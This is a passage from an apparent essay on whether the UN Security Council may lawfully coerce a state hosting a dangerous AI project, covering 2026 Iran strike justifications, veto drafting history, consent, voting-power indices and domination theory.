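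The American justification in 2026 relied more on past violence. The United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) listed attacks since 1979 by Iran and groups it supports, and called the new operation the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict. A longer memorandum by the State Department's legal adviser, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), followed in April. It argued that the conflict had been under way since June 2025 at the latest, that the ceasefire had only paused it, and that a state in an ongoing conflict does not have to show before each operation that a new attack is imminent. The memorandum stated that the United States was not relying on imminence at all, though a footnote added that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack might come before a hostile state had the weapon.

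This reasoning relies on earlier attacks, so it does not need to settle whether a weapons programme can be an armed attack. It works only if the right of self-defence survived the pause in fighting. Graham's manual partly supports this. It holds that a temporary ceasefire does not use up the right, provided the armed attack persists, as it does when an invader still occupies territory. After a permanent ceasefire, the state must show that a new armed attack has occurred.

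Finucane found that the memorandum identifies no Iranian attack on either country after June 2025. In his reply in Just Security, he also says he thinks the State Department confused the rules on the conduct of war with the rules on starting one. The rules on conduct, such as the protection of prisoners, can apply from the capture of a single soldier. If their application were enough to dispense with the rules on starting a war, Russia could have defended its 2022 invasion of Ukraine by pointing to the fighting it had begun there years earlier. Finucane adds that President Trump had announced an "Official END" to the 2025 war. He also argues that force was not necessary, because the Omani mediators expected technical talks to resume the following week.

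Most international lawyers agreed that the 2026 attack on Iran was unlawful, law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen write in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). They had regarded Israel's attack in June 2025 as part of a continuing war of self-defence, but found that case harder to make in 2026, after several ceasefires and severe damage to Iran's nuclear programme. They also note that many governments reacted mildly. Canada and Australia supported the operation, and Germany's chancellor said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect. But Spain and Italy rejected the operation's legality, and China and Russia condemned it.

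Shany and Cohen suggest that some governments may regard the attack as illegal but legitimate, as many did with Kosovo. Others may believe that the law cannot require a state to wait for its own destruction while the Council does nothing. Other lawyers replied in Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) that the Council's paralysis was no excuse, because the United States and Israel never sought its approval and would not have won nine votes even without a veto. Nobody tested that prediction, but the failure to ask weakens any claim that the Council left them no alternative. The lawyers also point out that neither government has proposed a right of self-preservation that its adversaries could use as well. In November 2026, Iran's foreign minister was still contesting the American case, arguing that future risks alone do not establish self-defence (EconoTimes, *Iran's Araghchi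 Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes*, 2026).

The critics have the better legal argument, and mild reactions from other governments do not change this. A new customary rule requires states to regard a practice as lawful, and several of the sympathetic governments avoided calling this one lawful. A coalition that bombed the AI project would have an even weaker case if the host state had no record of attacking anyone.

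### Legal limits on what the Council can permit

If the coalition obtained a resolution, its air strikes would be lawful only if the resolution was within the Council's powers. Article 24(2) of the Charter requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's Purposes and Principles. Trahan (2022), in *Vetoes and the UN Charter*, reads this as binding the Council to international law in general. The text is less clear, because Article 1 mentions "the principles of justice and international law" in a passage on settling disputes peacefully but does not repeat the phrase in the separate passage on collective measures against threats. Trahan relies on the drafting history and judges' opinions to extend those principles to enforcement. Trahan also finds persuasive the more cautious position that the Council must at least respect peremptory norms, good faith, fundamental human rights and the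 basic rules of war.

Peremptory norms are the firmest of these limits. Under Article 103, Council decisions prevail over other treaties, but a peremptory norm ranks above the Charter. In a 1993 case about genocide in Bosnia, Judge Elihu Lauterpacht of the International Court of Justice wrote that Council resolutions could not prevail over such a norm. According to Graham's manual, the Council can still authorize force even though the ban on force is peremptory, because the ban already contains its exceptions, including Council authorization. The Council could therefore permit an air force to destroy the project's laboratories, but not to attack the civilians in the nearby town.

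Courts have had few chances to apply these limits. In 1992, the United States and the United Kingdom wanted Libya to hand over two men suspected of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that a 1971 treaty on aviation safety allowed it to prosecute them itself, and asked the International Court of Justice for protection. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. The Court then refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five, holding that the duty to carry out the resolution appeared to prevail over the treaty. It had not finally ruled on whether the resolution was valid when the parties ended the case in 2003.

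Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial before the tribunal that the Council created in 1993 for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, argued that the Council had no power to create a court. The trial judges accepted that the Council would exceed its powers if it acted "arbitrarily or for an ulterior purpose", but declined to review its decision. In October 1995 the appeals judges did review it, because they had to know whether their own tribunal was lawful. They rejected the idea that a Council decision is beyond legal examination and held that the Charter limits the Council. They ruled against Tadić because the Council has wide discretion within those limits, and Article 41 allowed it to set up a tribunal.

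European courts have mostly reviewed what governments do to carry out resolutions, not the resolutions themselves. In Kadi's case, a lower EU court held in 2005 that it could test the freeze on his assets only against peremptory norms, and it found no violation. In 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed and applied the full range of rights in EU law, reasoning that an international agreement could not displace the EU's own constitutional principles. It kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The judgment added to pressure on the Council, which created an independent ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal from its sanctions list.

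The European Court of Human Rights took a less confrontational approach in *Al-Dulimi* (2016). Switzerland had frozen the assets of an Iraqi whom the Council had listed as a former finance official of Saddam Hussein's secret services. The Swiss courts checked that his name was on the list but refused to examine the listing further. The human rights court ruled by fifteen votes to two that this had denied him a fair hearing. It presumed that the Council did not intend states to violate human rights unless a resolution clearly said so. The Swiss courts should therefore have made sure that the listing was not arbitrary, and they could have done so without disobeying the Council.

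None of these courts annulled a Council resolution, and none has a general power to do so. A scientist from the project might persuade a European court to release frozen savings. The host government would find it much harder to challenge the order to shut the project down, because it would need a court with jurisdiction and would face a presumption that the resolution was valid. White sees a political check in the Council's dependence on states to carry out sanctions. If most members believe that the Council has exceeded its powers, they may comply less. White considers one resolution from 2002 unlawful. In it, the Council shielded some personnel in UN missions from the International Criminal Court without finding any threat to the peace.

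### Whether the law limits the veto

If the Charter limits what the Council can do, it may also limit a permanent member's use of the veto. Trahan (2022) argues in *Why the Veto Power Is Not Unlimited* that the Charter does limit vetoes that block a response to genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

Trahan offers three grounds. The veto comes from a treaty, so it ranks below the peremptory ban on these crimes. The Charter binds the Council and its members to the UN's purposes and to good faith, so a veto that defies them exceeds the power the Charter gave. And permanent members remain bound by their other treaties when they vote. Under the Genocide Convention, for example, they must try to prevent genocide once they learn of a serious risk of it, and a veto that blocks preventive measures could violate that duty.

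The most basic objection is that the veto is not subject to law, at least under Chapter VII. Trahan replies that permanent members hold the veto only because the Charter gives it to them, so they cannot have more power than it confers. The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in a 1948 opinion on admitting new UN members, which held that a state could not make its vote for an applicant depend on conditions that the Charter did not contain. But the Charter lists the conditions for membership and has no similar list of reasons for refusing sanctions or force. The Court also observed that nobody can control the reasons in a voter's mind, which makes bad faith difficult to prove.

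Even if the veto is subject to law, a particular veto may still be legal. A permanent member might sincerely believe that the proposed measure would make the killing worse. Diplomats also asked Trahan whether the argument covered every draft or only those with nine votes in favour, and who would decide that atrocities were occurring. Some were reluctant to damage relations with a permanent member. Others feared that the Court might rule the wrong way, or that an advisory opinion would change nothing because it would not be binding. Trahan treats most of these as practical questions rather than objections to the legal argument.

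The effect of an unlawful veto on the draft resolution is also unclear. In *Vetoes and the UN Charter*, Trahan considers whether such a veto would be void from the start or only open to challenge. If it were void, a resolution with nine votes might count as adopted, and states that disagreed about the veto could also disagree about whether a war was lawful. If it were only open to challenge, the resolution would stay blocked while a court considered the challenge.

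A veto that protected the AI project would probably fall outside Trahan's argument, unless the project was part of an atrocity. The duty of good faith is broader, and someone might invoke it against a permanent member that used its veto only to protect its own companies. But that member could answer that it considered the project safe, and the other states would still lack authorization to use force.

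## Consent: whether states agreed to the Council's authority

If the Council ordered the host government to shut down its project and the government protested, other governments could answer that it had agreed to obey. Every UN member has accepted the Charter, including the veto, the duty to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 24(1), under which the Council acts on members' behalf. On this argument, a government that calls the Council a privileged club is objecting to terms it agreed to.

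The argument is that the host consented in advance to the Council's authority, not to this particular order. Under the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, most decisions needed the agreement of every member present, so a state on the League's Council could refuse each measure as it came up. UN members gave up that protection when they joined, and because the Security Council decides for itself what threatens the peace, they could not know what they would have to accept. A contract that sends all future disputes to an arbitrator is similar. It can bind the party that later loses, but its moral force depends partly on how that party came to sign and on who picked the arbitrator.

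### How the great powers wrote the terms

American, British and Soviet officials met at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in August 1944. Chinese officials replaced the Soviets for the last phase, because the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to negotiate alongside China, Japan's enemy. The resulting draft, reprinted in the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*, gave permanent seats to the four governments and, "in due course", to France. It already contained the promise that the Council would act on the members' behalf, but left the voting rule blank.

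*The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James 2024) shows that the leaders of all four governments wanted a veto but differed over whether a permanent member could use it in its own disputes. The Soviet Union, which expected to have few friends on the Council, insisted that it could. The other three at first thought that a party to a dispute should abstain, but in January 1945 President Roosevelt worried that a quarrel with Mexico might come before the Council and the United States would be unable to vote. At Yalta in February, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the formula that became Article 27, under which a party to a dispute would have to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement but could still veto enforcement.

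The other founding members saw the voting rule only after this. In March the four governments called a conference in San Francisco and invited states that had joined the wartime alliance and declared war on Germany or Japan. Fifty delegations eventually attended, four of them from Africa: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa. Each delegation had one vote, and substantive decisions required a two-thirds majority of those voting.

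Many smaller states objected to the veto. According to Stojkovski in *The Veto in the UN Security Council*, they worried mainly that the Council would fail to act when it should. Herbert Vere Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the opposition. He was willing to let the great powers veto the use of force, because they would do most of the fighting, but saw no reason why one state should be able to stop the Council from conciliating a dispute between others. On 22 May the critics sent the sponsoring governments 23 questions about how the veto would work. The sponsors replied on 7 June that they could not be expected to accept a duty to act on decisions they had opposed. They added that the permanent members of the League's Council had always had a veto, and that elected members could also block a draft by voting together.

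Australia then proposed to remove the veto from peaceful settlement and keep it for enforcement. In *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable sent home on 11 June, Evatt predicted defeat because "under great pressure most countries will yield and hope for improvement in the future". About a day later, he reported ten votes for the amendment, twenty against, fifteen abstentions and five absences. Supporters included New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although they had said they supported Australia's general position. Evatt's cables and the UN's own history contradict Stojkovski's description of this as a vote on abolishing great-power unanimity altogether.

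During the debates, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the other delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they could also say "We tore up the charter!" He then ripped up a copy of the draft and threw the pieces on the table. The committee approved the voting rule by thirty votes to two, with Colombia and Cuba against and fifteen abstentions.

If all fifteen abstaining states had voted against the veto rule, it would have had thirty votes out of forty-seven, just short of the required two-thirds. The smaller states could therefore have blocked the veto, but chose not to because they believed that the great powers would abandon the organization without it.

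The permanent members can accurately be called "self-appointed", because three or four governments chose who would hold the seats, included themselves and agreed on their own privileges before asking anyone else. The word fits France less well, since France at first signalled that it would decline a permanent seat and the American secretary of state pressed it to accept. The word is also misleading if it implies that nobody else agreed, because the other founders voted on the text and ratified it, although they did so under an ultimatum.

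### Whether refusal was a real option

Delegates soon disagreed about whether the ultimatum had undermined their consent. At the General Assembly in 1946, Cuba's representative argued that the veto was null and void because the small powers had accepted it under pressure. The New Zealand Delegation (1947) reported this speech and its own government's position that New Zealand had also accepted the Charter under pressure but would abide by it. Several Latin American delegates resented the suggestion that pressure explained their abstentions. Their protest is some evidence that they had made a considered choice, although few governments like to admit that they gave in to pressure.

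Cuba's legal claim was weak. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids treaties obtained through the unlawful threat or use of force, and the great powers at San Francisco threatened only to withhold their cooperation. Morally, that threat matters more if the smaller states had no tolerable alternative. Connally told the conference that the United States could instead ally with Britain and the Soviet Union. Small states would then have faced the same three armies without a Charter, a General Assembly or elected seats. They had good reason to prefer the Charter, but mainly because the great powers were so much stronger.

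Opponents of the veto might have won a better bargain. In *Evatt to Bruce* (1945), a confidential cable sent after the conference, Evatt wrote that a large majority had wanted to limit the veto to military and economic sanctions, and that the Soviets would have conceded most of this if the others had stood firm. Stalin had in fact dropped a demand days earlier that the veto cover even the discussion of a dispute. But Evatt was defending a campaign he had lost, and the American Senate wanted the veto as much as the Soviet government did. James concludes that the number of vetoes, who held them and what they covered could all have been different, but that there would have been no UN without at least three vetoes.

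The pressure was also easier to justify for some uses of the veto than for others. No state owed the rest a promise to send its army wherever a majority voted, so the great powers could fairly refuse to join without a veto over enforcement. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* records that even Evatt conceded it might be necessary to accept a veto on sanctions. The case for extending the veto to conciliation and to Charter amendments was much weaker. An order against the project would fall under Chapter VII, where the founders consented to the voting rule least grudgingly.

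States that refused to sign the Charter would not have avoided the Council's authority. Article 2(6) requires the UN to ensure that non-members act in accordance with its principles, as far as is necessary to maintain international peace and security. A non-member could therefore become a target of Council action, and it would have no vote in the General Assembly, which elects ten of the Council's members.

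### States that joined later

The UN had 51 original members and now has 193. Many of those that joined later were colonies in 1945, represented at San Francisco by others or not at all. James notes that the most prominent figure there from sub-Saharan Africa was Jan Smuts, who led South Africa's white minority government. India took part while still under British rule. The conference also limited UN trusteeship, a system of supervised administration, to former League mandates, territories taken from the enemy and colonies that their rulers volunteered. This largely exempted the British and French empires. One French diplomat recommended the veto to Paris as a way to stop the Council from meddling in "affairs which are our own".

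New states could not negotiate the Council's voting rule when they became independent, and had to accept it as it stood or stay out of the United Nations. Under Article 4, an applicant must accept the obligations in the Charter, and the Assembly can admit it only on the Council's recommendation, which a permanent member can veto. In 1946 the Soviet Union opposed admitting Ireland and Portugal on the ground that it had no diplomatic relations with them.

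Such terms do not by themselves cancel consent. Most people who open a bank account accept a contract they had no part in writing, and it binds them if its terms are reasonable and they could have managed without the account. Switzerland managed without UN membership until 2002, when its voters approved it after rejecting it in 1986. Staying out was harder for newly independent countries, because a UN seat confirmed to the world that they were states. Their governments chose to apply, many of them eagerly, but they chose membership as a whole, so their applications are poor evidence that they approved of the veto.

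In 1963 member states voted in the General Assembly to amend the Charter, enlarging the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raising the required majority from seven votes to nine. The US Senate's *United Nations Charter Amendments* records that this did not change the permanent seats or the veto.

### Terms that five members can keep in place

Under Article 108, an amendment to the Charter needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members. Article 109 allows a general conference to review the Charter, but any changes it recommends need the same ratifications. Each permanent member can therefore block any amendment that would remove its veto.

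At San Francisco, several delegations said they would accept the voting rule more readily if a later conference could revise it without the agreement of all the permanent members. Australia proposed that an amendment should pass if the Assembly approved it twice by two-thirds, with three permanent members in the majority (Department of External Affairs, 1945), but the proposal failed. In 1946 New Zealand's representative called the permanent veto on amendments "a monumental piece of human folly", and Cuba asked for a conference to revise the Charter. The Assembly's political committee rejected Cuba's request by 27 votes to 8, although more than three-quarters of the UN's members had expressed dissatisfaction with the voting rule or its use. Many saw no point in voting for a revision that a single permanent member could block.

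A rule that is hard to change can still rest on consent. Parties to an ordinary treaty usually cannot change one another's obligations without agreement, so each can in effect veto amendments that affect it. The Charter is unusual because only the five permanent members keep this protection. An amendment binds all the others once it takes effect, even those that voted against it. If an ordinary supermajority could revise the veto, members' failure to do so would suggest that they accepted it. Because Article 108 lets any permanent member block an amendment, that failure may only mean that the others expect an attempt to be blocked.

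The UN Charter has no clause on withdrawal, but the founding conference adopted a declaration that the UN would not compel a state to stay in exceptional circumstances. One of its examples was an amendment that won the necessary majority but was not ratified, so a member could leave if a permanent member blocked a reform by refusing to ratify it. Indonesia, the only state to have announced its withdrawal, did so in 1965 and returned the following year. Leaving is a poor remedy for a state that fears the Council's coercion, because the Council can also act against non-members.

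### Governments and their peoples

The Charter opens with the words "We the Peoples of the United Nations". The drafters knew that this was not literally true, and they ended the preamble by stating that the governments had agreed to the text. Some of those governments had a reasonable claim to speak for their people, such as that of the United States, whose Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. Others had little or no claim, such as Poland's, which the Soviet Union had installed, and South Africa's, which most South Africans had no vote in choosing.

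International law mostly ignores this difference. A treaty still binds a state after its government changes, because otherwise no country could rely on another's promises. That is a good reason for the legal rule, but a dictator's signature does not give his subjects a moral duty they would not otherwise have. If the project's host is a democracy whose parliament has debated its UN membership, its citizens have weaker grounds to disown the promise than people who have never been able to vote their rulers out.

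A government's consent also has limits, however it came to power. A state can waive its own protection against attack, and by joining the UN it arguably does so for cases where the Council authorizes force. But a technician in the project's laboratory has a separate claim not to be killed, which the government cannot waive by treaty. Anyone who bombs the laboratory needs a further justification, such as the danger to others and the lack of a less harmful way to stop it.

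### Continued membership, elections and fair play

Defenders of the Council can argue, without relying on what happened in 1945, that members have consented to its authority by staying for decades, paying their contributions and bringing disputes to it. Philosophers call this tacit consent. David Hume made the classic objection to it in 1748, when he compared people who supposedly consent to a government by remaining in the country to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. States have more freedom than Hume's passenger, but a state that left the UN would lose its voice there and the Council could still act against it. Staying therefore shows only that a state considers membership better than leaving.

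Governments also compete for the elected seats, as Kyrgyzstan and the Philippines did through four rounds of voting in June 2026. Campaigning for a seat suggests that a government does not consider the Council wholly illegitimate, but it may want the seat because the Council is powerful, whether or not that power is rightful. Colombia, which had voted against the veto at San Francisco, won a seat the next year. Opposition parties likewise stand in elections under rules they consider unfair. Candidates do accept a narrower duty to be consistent, since a state that has voted for sanctions against others can hardly claim that the Council has no authority when it faces sanctions itself.

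The fair-play argument does not depend on consent. In 1955 Hart argued that people who benefit from others' compliance with the rules of a joint enterprise owe them the same compliance, and John Rawls later developed the idea. Article 2(2) of the Charter has a similar logic, since it requires members to fulfil their obligations so that all of them can enjoy the benefits of membership. Suppose nineteen of the twenty countries that make the project's equipment give up their sales because of an embargo. The twentieth gains as much as they do from the reduced danger. If it then sells to the host at a high price, it takes advantage of their restraint.

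Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people cannot place others under an obligation by giving them benefits they did not ask for. In Nozick's example, neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street, and a resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts does not owe them a day's work in return. A more peaceful world is a benefit of this kind, because states receive it whether they want it or not. The objection is weaker for states that use the Council, for example by asking it for help.

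Rawls also required that the scheme itself be just, or nearly so. The Council's burdens fall unequally, because a permanent member can veto any sanctions against itself. In exchange, the great powers were to supply most of the force that protected everyone else. They never concluded the agreements that would have put troops at the Council's disposal, so they have kept the veto while delivering only part of what was meant to justify it. Fair play therefore gives the twentieth supplier a reason not to undercut the other nineteen, though the supplier owes that restraint to them more than to the permanent members. Fair play gives the host much less reason to shut the project down, especially if the host believes that the embargo only harms it.

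### The Council as a trustee

If the Council holds its power on behalf of the members, it might lose that power by betraying them. In 1946 the United States itself described the permanent members as "trustees for all". Tan, in *Who Holds the Real Veto*, written after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, turns this idea into a legal argument:

1. States had a right to use force before 1945, and in Article 24 they conferred it on the Council for their common benefit.
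2. The article gives the Council "primary" responsibility, which implies that some responsibility remains elsewhere.
3. Article 2(2) requires good faith, and a trustee who acts in bad faith breaks the trust.
4. When that happens, the power to use force returns to the members.

Tan thinks a veto releases them only if there is evidence of bad faith or of reckless disregard for the Council's duties. Even then, force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. In support, Tan cites Slovenia, which told the Council during the Kosovo war that permanent members had failed in their special responsibility. Tan also recalls that in 1999 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked whether a coalition, had one been ready to defend the Tutsi during the Rwandan genocide, should have stood aside if it did not receive prompt authorization.

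Almost everyone would say no, but this answer does not establish the legal right that Tan wants. It may only show that states should sometimes break the law. Tan rejects this as sophistry and prefers an exception inside the Charter, which a court could define and limit. The drafting history counts against such an exception. At San Francisco, France proposed that members should keep the right to act as they considered necessary if the Council failed to reach a decision. The founders left this proposal out of the Charter, which suggests that most of them did not want it, though Tan treats it as a sign of what they had in mind. The word "primary" is also weak support. In 1962 the International Court of Justice read it as leaving a secondary responsibility to the General Assembly, a collective body. No comparable authority supports Tan's further step from the Assembly to any single state.

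Another weakness, which Tan admits, is that states wanting to use force would be the first to judge whether the Council had acted in bad faith. He relies on public criticism to restrain them, citing the fall in Tony Blair's popularity after the invasion of Iraq. But that fall came only after the war had begun, and a government without elections or a free press might suffer no political harm at all.

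Suppose a permanent member vetoed action against the project to protect its own companies. This would plausibly be a breach of trust, and the trusteeship argument gives the other members good grounds to condemn the veto and take the matter to the Assembly. They could stop selling equipment without relying on the argument, because they never gave up that freedom. If a neighbour of the host state bombed the laboratories in the name of the trust, it would be attacking another beneficiary, since the Council acts on the host's behalf too.

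## Oligarchy: the objection to permanent seats and vetoes

The host government might admit that it joined the UN freely and promised to obey the Council, but still object to the Council's structure. Five governments hold privileges that the other 188 cannot win in any election, so critics call the Council an oligarchy, meaning rule by a few. Kenya's president, William Ruto, made this complaint to the General Assembly in September 2026, saying that the equality of states "ends at the doors of the security council", according to ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026).

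The complaint is that nobody can remove the permanent members, that their votes count for far more than anyone else's, that they judge their own cases, and that whole regions of the world have no permanent seat.

### Members that nobody can remove

An elected member leaves the Council after two years, and the Assembly can later decline to elect it again. The Assembly has no such power over a permanent member. It can expel a state from the UN for persistently violating the Charter's principles, but Article 6 requires the Council to recommend the expulsion, and a permanent member could veto its own. The five also control who becomes Secretary-General, the official best placed to criticize them. Ibrahim Gambari, a former Nigerian foreign minister, points out in Dominican Republic Post's *UNGA81* (2026) that nobody can get the job without the agreement of all five.

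Defenders answer that the Council needs the strongest states more than they need it, and that an election could remove a great power just when peace depended on its cooperation. Johnstone, in *Revitalising UN Collective Security*, recalls that the founders thought the UN would be seriously weakened without the great powers, as the League of Nations had been. But the League is awkward evidence for permanent seats, because Germany, Japan and Italy all had them on its Council and still left in the 1930s.

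Even if permanent seats keep great powers in the UN, that is a reason to seat whichever states are strongest at the time. The Charter instead names five countries, and it would still name them if one became poor and weak.

### How much each vote weighs

The permanent members' votes weigh more because any permanent member can block a resolution that has the required nine votes. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure such differences in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*.

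If the fifteen members join the supporters of a resolution one at a time, the member whose arrival turns a losing group into a winning one is called pivotal. A member's score on the Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

An elected member is pivotal only if it arrives ninth and all five permanent members have already arrived. The calculation has two steps:

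1. The chance that a given member arrives ninth is 1 in 15.
2. The six members who arrive later must then all be elected ones. There are 3,003 ways to pick six of the other fourteen members, and only 84 of them include no permanent member.

Each elected member's score is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.0019, and the ten elected members together have about 0.019. The scores add up to 1, so the five permanent members share the remaining 0.981, which is about 0.196 each. By this measure, a permanent member has about 105 times as much power as an elected member.

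Adding elected seats barely reduces the permanent members' voting power. The enlargement of 1965 lowered their joint share only from 98.7 to 98.1 percent, according to Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*. Each elected member's share also fell, because more of them divided the small remainder.

The figure of 105 depends heavily on the method. The Banzhaf index, another common measure, counts the winning groups that would lose if a given member left, regardless of the order of arrival. Each permanent member is essential to all 848 possible winning groups on the Council and each elected member to 84, a ratio of about ten to one. Both measures show a large inequality, but neither can establish its exact size.

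Both calculations also ignore the possibility that a permanent member abstains, in which case a resolution needs more votes from elected members. In 2011 the Council authorized force in Libya by ten votes to none, with Russia and China among the five members abstaining. Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa all voted in favour, and any two of them could have stopped the resolution by abstaining. *The UN Security Council* (Cai, van den Herik and colleagues, 2024) describes the African members as jointly holding a de facto veto.

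The indices also treat every combination of members as equally likely, although the United States and the United Kingdom vote together far more often than the United States and Russia. They do not measure who writes the drafts, who offers aid in exchange for votes, or how often the threat of a veto stops a proposal before a vote. And they cover only the fifteen members, while the other 178 states have no vote.

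The best reply to the charge of unequal votes is that a veto is only a power to refuse. No permanent member can order the host to close its project, and the host has little to fear from a state whose special power is to block Council action. Elected members also have some power to refuse. India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, told the Assembly in October 2026 that sanctions committees work by consensus, so any Council member can block a proposal there, usually without explaining why (webindia123, *Veto should not be an instrument of narrow political expediency*, 2026).

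This reply would satisfy a state that wants the Council to leave it alone. It offers little to a state that neighbours the host and wants protection, because that state is harmed when the Council refuses to act. An elected member's power to block also ends with its two-year term.

### Judging one's own case

Article 27(3) requires Council members to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes to which they are parties, but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. This exception seems backwards, since a biased vote does more damage when the decision is binding.

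The founders treated peaceful settlement and enforcement differently. In peaceful settlement, the Council resembles a mediator or a judge. It hears both sides and recommends terms, and a great power that loses the vote can still reject them. The founders could therefore apply the ordinary principle that nobody should judge their own case. But the great powers would not accept an enforcement system that could send armies against one of them.

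Members have not kept even to the narrow rule. In 1960, Argentina did not vote on its own complaint that Israeli agents had abducted Adolf Eichmann from its territory, but few states have followed its example since. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine. Cai and colleagues report that Norway appealed to the spirit of the Charter, under which parties to a dispute should abstain.

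One defence of the exception is that a court can exclude a biased judge because the police will enforce its ruling against whoever loses, and no police force can do that to a state with thousands of nuclear weapons. Johnstone also warns against blaming the veto too much for the response to Ukraine. The United States and its allies could have fought for Ukraine under the right of collective self-defence, without a Council vote. They chose not to, for reasons that would have applied even if Russia had no veto.

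That defence works for military force, but the exception covers everything under Chapter VII. This includes measures that do not start a war, such as an order to admit inspectors to a laboratory or to stop selling it equipment. The defence also does not cover vetoes that protect a friendly state. The United States had cast 95 vetoes by August 2026, often to shield Israel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

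### Regions without a permanent seat

No country in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean has a permanent seat, and Asia has only China's. The Council adopted 24 resolutions under Chapter VII in 2025, and 18 of them concerned Africa, according to the Dominican Republic Post. Not all of these coerced an African government, since many Chapter VII resolutions renew peacekeeping missions that the host country wants. Still, Africa takes up most of the Council's enforcement work but has no permanent part in deciding on it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in September 2026 that this was no longer defensible (allAfrica, 2026).

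One answer is that new permanent seats would enlarge the oligarchy without making it answer to more people, because a permanent seat belongs to a state, not a region. Africa's three elected members have to win votes in the Assembly, whereas a permanent Nigerian member would never face another election, and Nigeria's neighbours might not feel that it spoke for them. Fola Aina, a political scientist in London, told Al Jazeera that a permanent seat would let Nigeria "consolidate its position as a regional hegemon".

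The war in Libya shows how little influence an elected seat may give a state after the vote. The African members could have defeated the authorization but allowed it, even though the African Union was working on a negotiated settlement. Cai and colleagues describe how the Western governments leading the operation then pushed the Union's plan aside. In May 2011 the Union declared that the military action had gone far beyond the Council's resolutions, but this had little effect. A permanent African member would have had more influence over the wording, but it could not have ended the authorization alone either, unless the resolution had included an expiry date.

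### Domination without abuse

A permanent member could accept all four charges and answer that it uses its privileges responsibly. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since 1989, and both have urged the other permanent members to use the veto less. If a privilege does no harm, it is unclear why other states should object to it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are dominated if they are subject to a power they do not control, even if its holder never uses it against them. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the kindness depends on the master's mood. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) applies this idea to whole peoples and argues that neither other states nor international agencies should dominate them.

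Permanent members can dominate others without doing anything improper. Suppose the Council imposes sanctions on the host with no expiry date, and the host then closes the project. The sanctions continue until the Council votes to end them, and any permanent member can prevent that, a power sometimes called a reverse veto. All five might behave well and let the sanctions end, but the host would still depend on the goodwill of each. It would have reason to flatter them or offer one of them a mining contract, and none of this would appear in the Council's voting record.

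Refusing to help can be domination when the party refused has nowhere else to turn. A woman who declines to lend her neighbour money does not dominate him, because he can try another lender, but a state that needs force for anything other than self-defence can ask only the Council. The five powers therefore dominate most where the Council is the only lawful source of help, and least where states can act without it, as they can with an export ban.

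Pettit objects to uncontrolled power, so controls on the Council would weaken his objection. For example, sanctions could expire unless the Council renewed them, or courts could review them. The permanent members have been wary of legal controls. When the International Law Commission drafted conclusions on peremptory norms, all five objected to the statement in its commentary that Council resolutions could not bind states if the resolutions conflicted with such norms. They feared that governments would use this statement as an excuse to disobey the Council. Cai and colleagues consider the worry valid and note that Germany and Australia, among others, also wanted safeguards against such misuse. The Commission kept the reference to the Council and emphasized procedures for settling disputes over whether a resolution conflicts with a peremptory norm.

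A government that complains of domination may itself be dominating its own people. Pettit holds that only states that represent their people can validly claim freedom from domination by outsiders. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges this restriction. This challenge is strong, because people who cannot control their own ruler gain nothing from a second, foreign ruler they also cannot control. The citizens of a dictatorship therefore have standing to object to outside domination even if their leader does not.

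The objection from domination counts most heavily against a duty to obey the Council. Such a duty would require the host to put the Council's judgment above its own, so it matters who the Council's members are and whom they answer to. A permission to stop the project could survive the objection more easily, because people in danger have a claim to protection even if the seats are distributed unfairly.

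### Legalized hegemony

The legal scholar Gerry Simpson's term "legalized hegemony" fits this arrangement better than "oligarchy" does. Oligarchs govern, but the five permanent members can do so only when none of them objects and at least four elected members agree. In a legalized hegemony, great powers hold special rights by law, smaller states recognize those rights, and the great powers treat one another roughly as equals. *Great powers and outlaw states* (Simpson, 2004) traces how a legal order based on the equality of states has accommodated great powers since the early nineteenth century.

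A strong state can threaten a weak one with or without a Charter. The Charter legalizes that strength by turning it into a right, which the state keeps even if its strength declines, and which lawyers can cite against anyone who resists. Smaller states have sometimes refused to grant such rights. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the United States, Germany and Britain proposed a world court on which eight great powers would always have a judge and the others would take turns. Ruy Barbosa of Brazil led the opposition, and the plan failed.

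Hegemony of this kind produces very uneven government. E-International Relations' *UN Security Council* describes a Council that moves between "complete irrelevance and imperial domination", depending on whether the great powers agree. This helps explain why a state might fear the Council on one issue and find it useless on the next, although "imperial" overstates the Council's dominance when those powers agree.

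### Three arguments for the veto

The founders accepted the veto because the UN would not have existed without it. But a rule that was once needed to reach an agreement may no longer do any good, so defenders also need to show that the veto is useful now.

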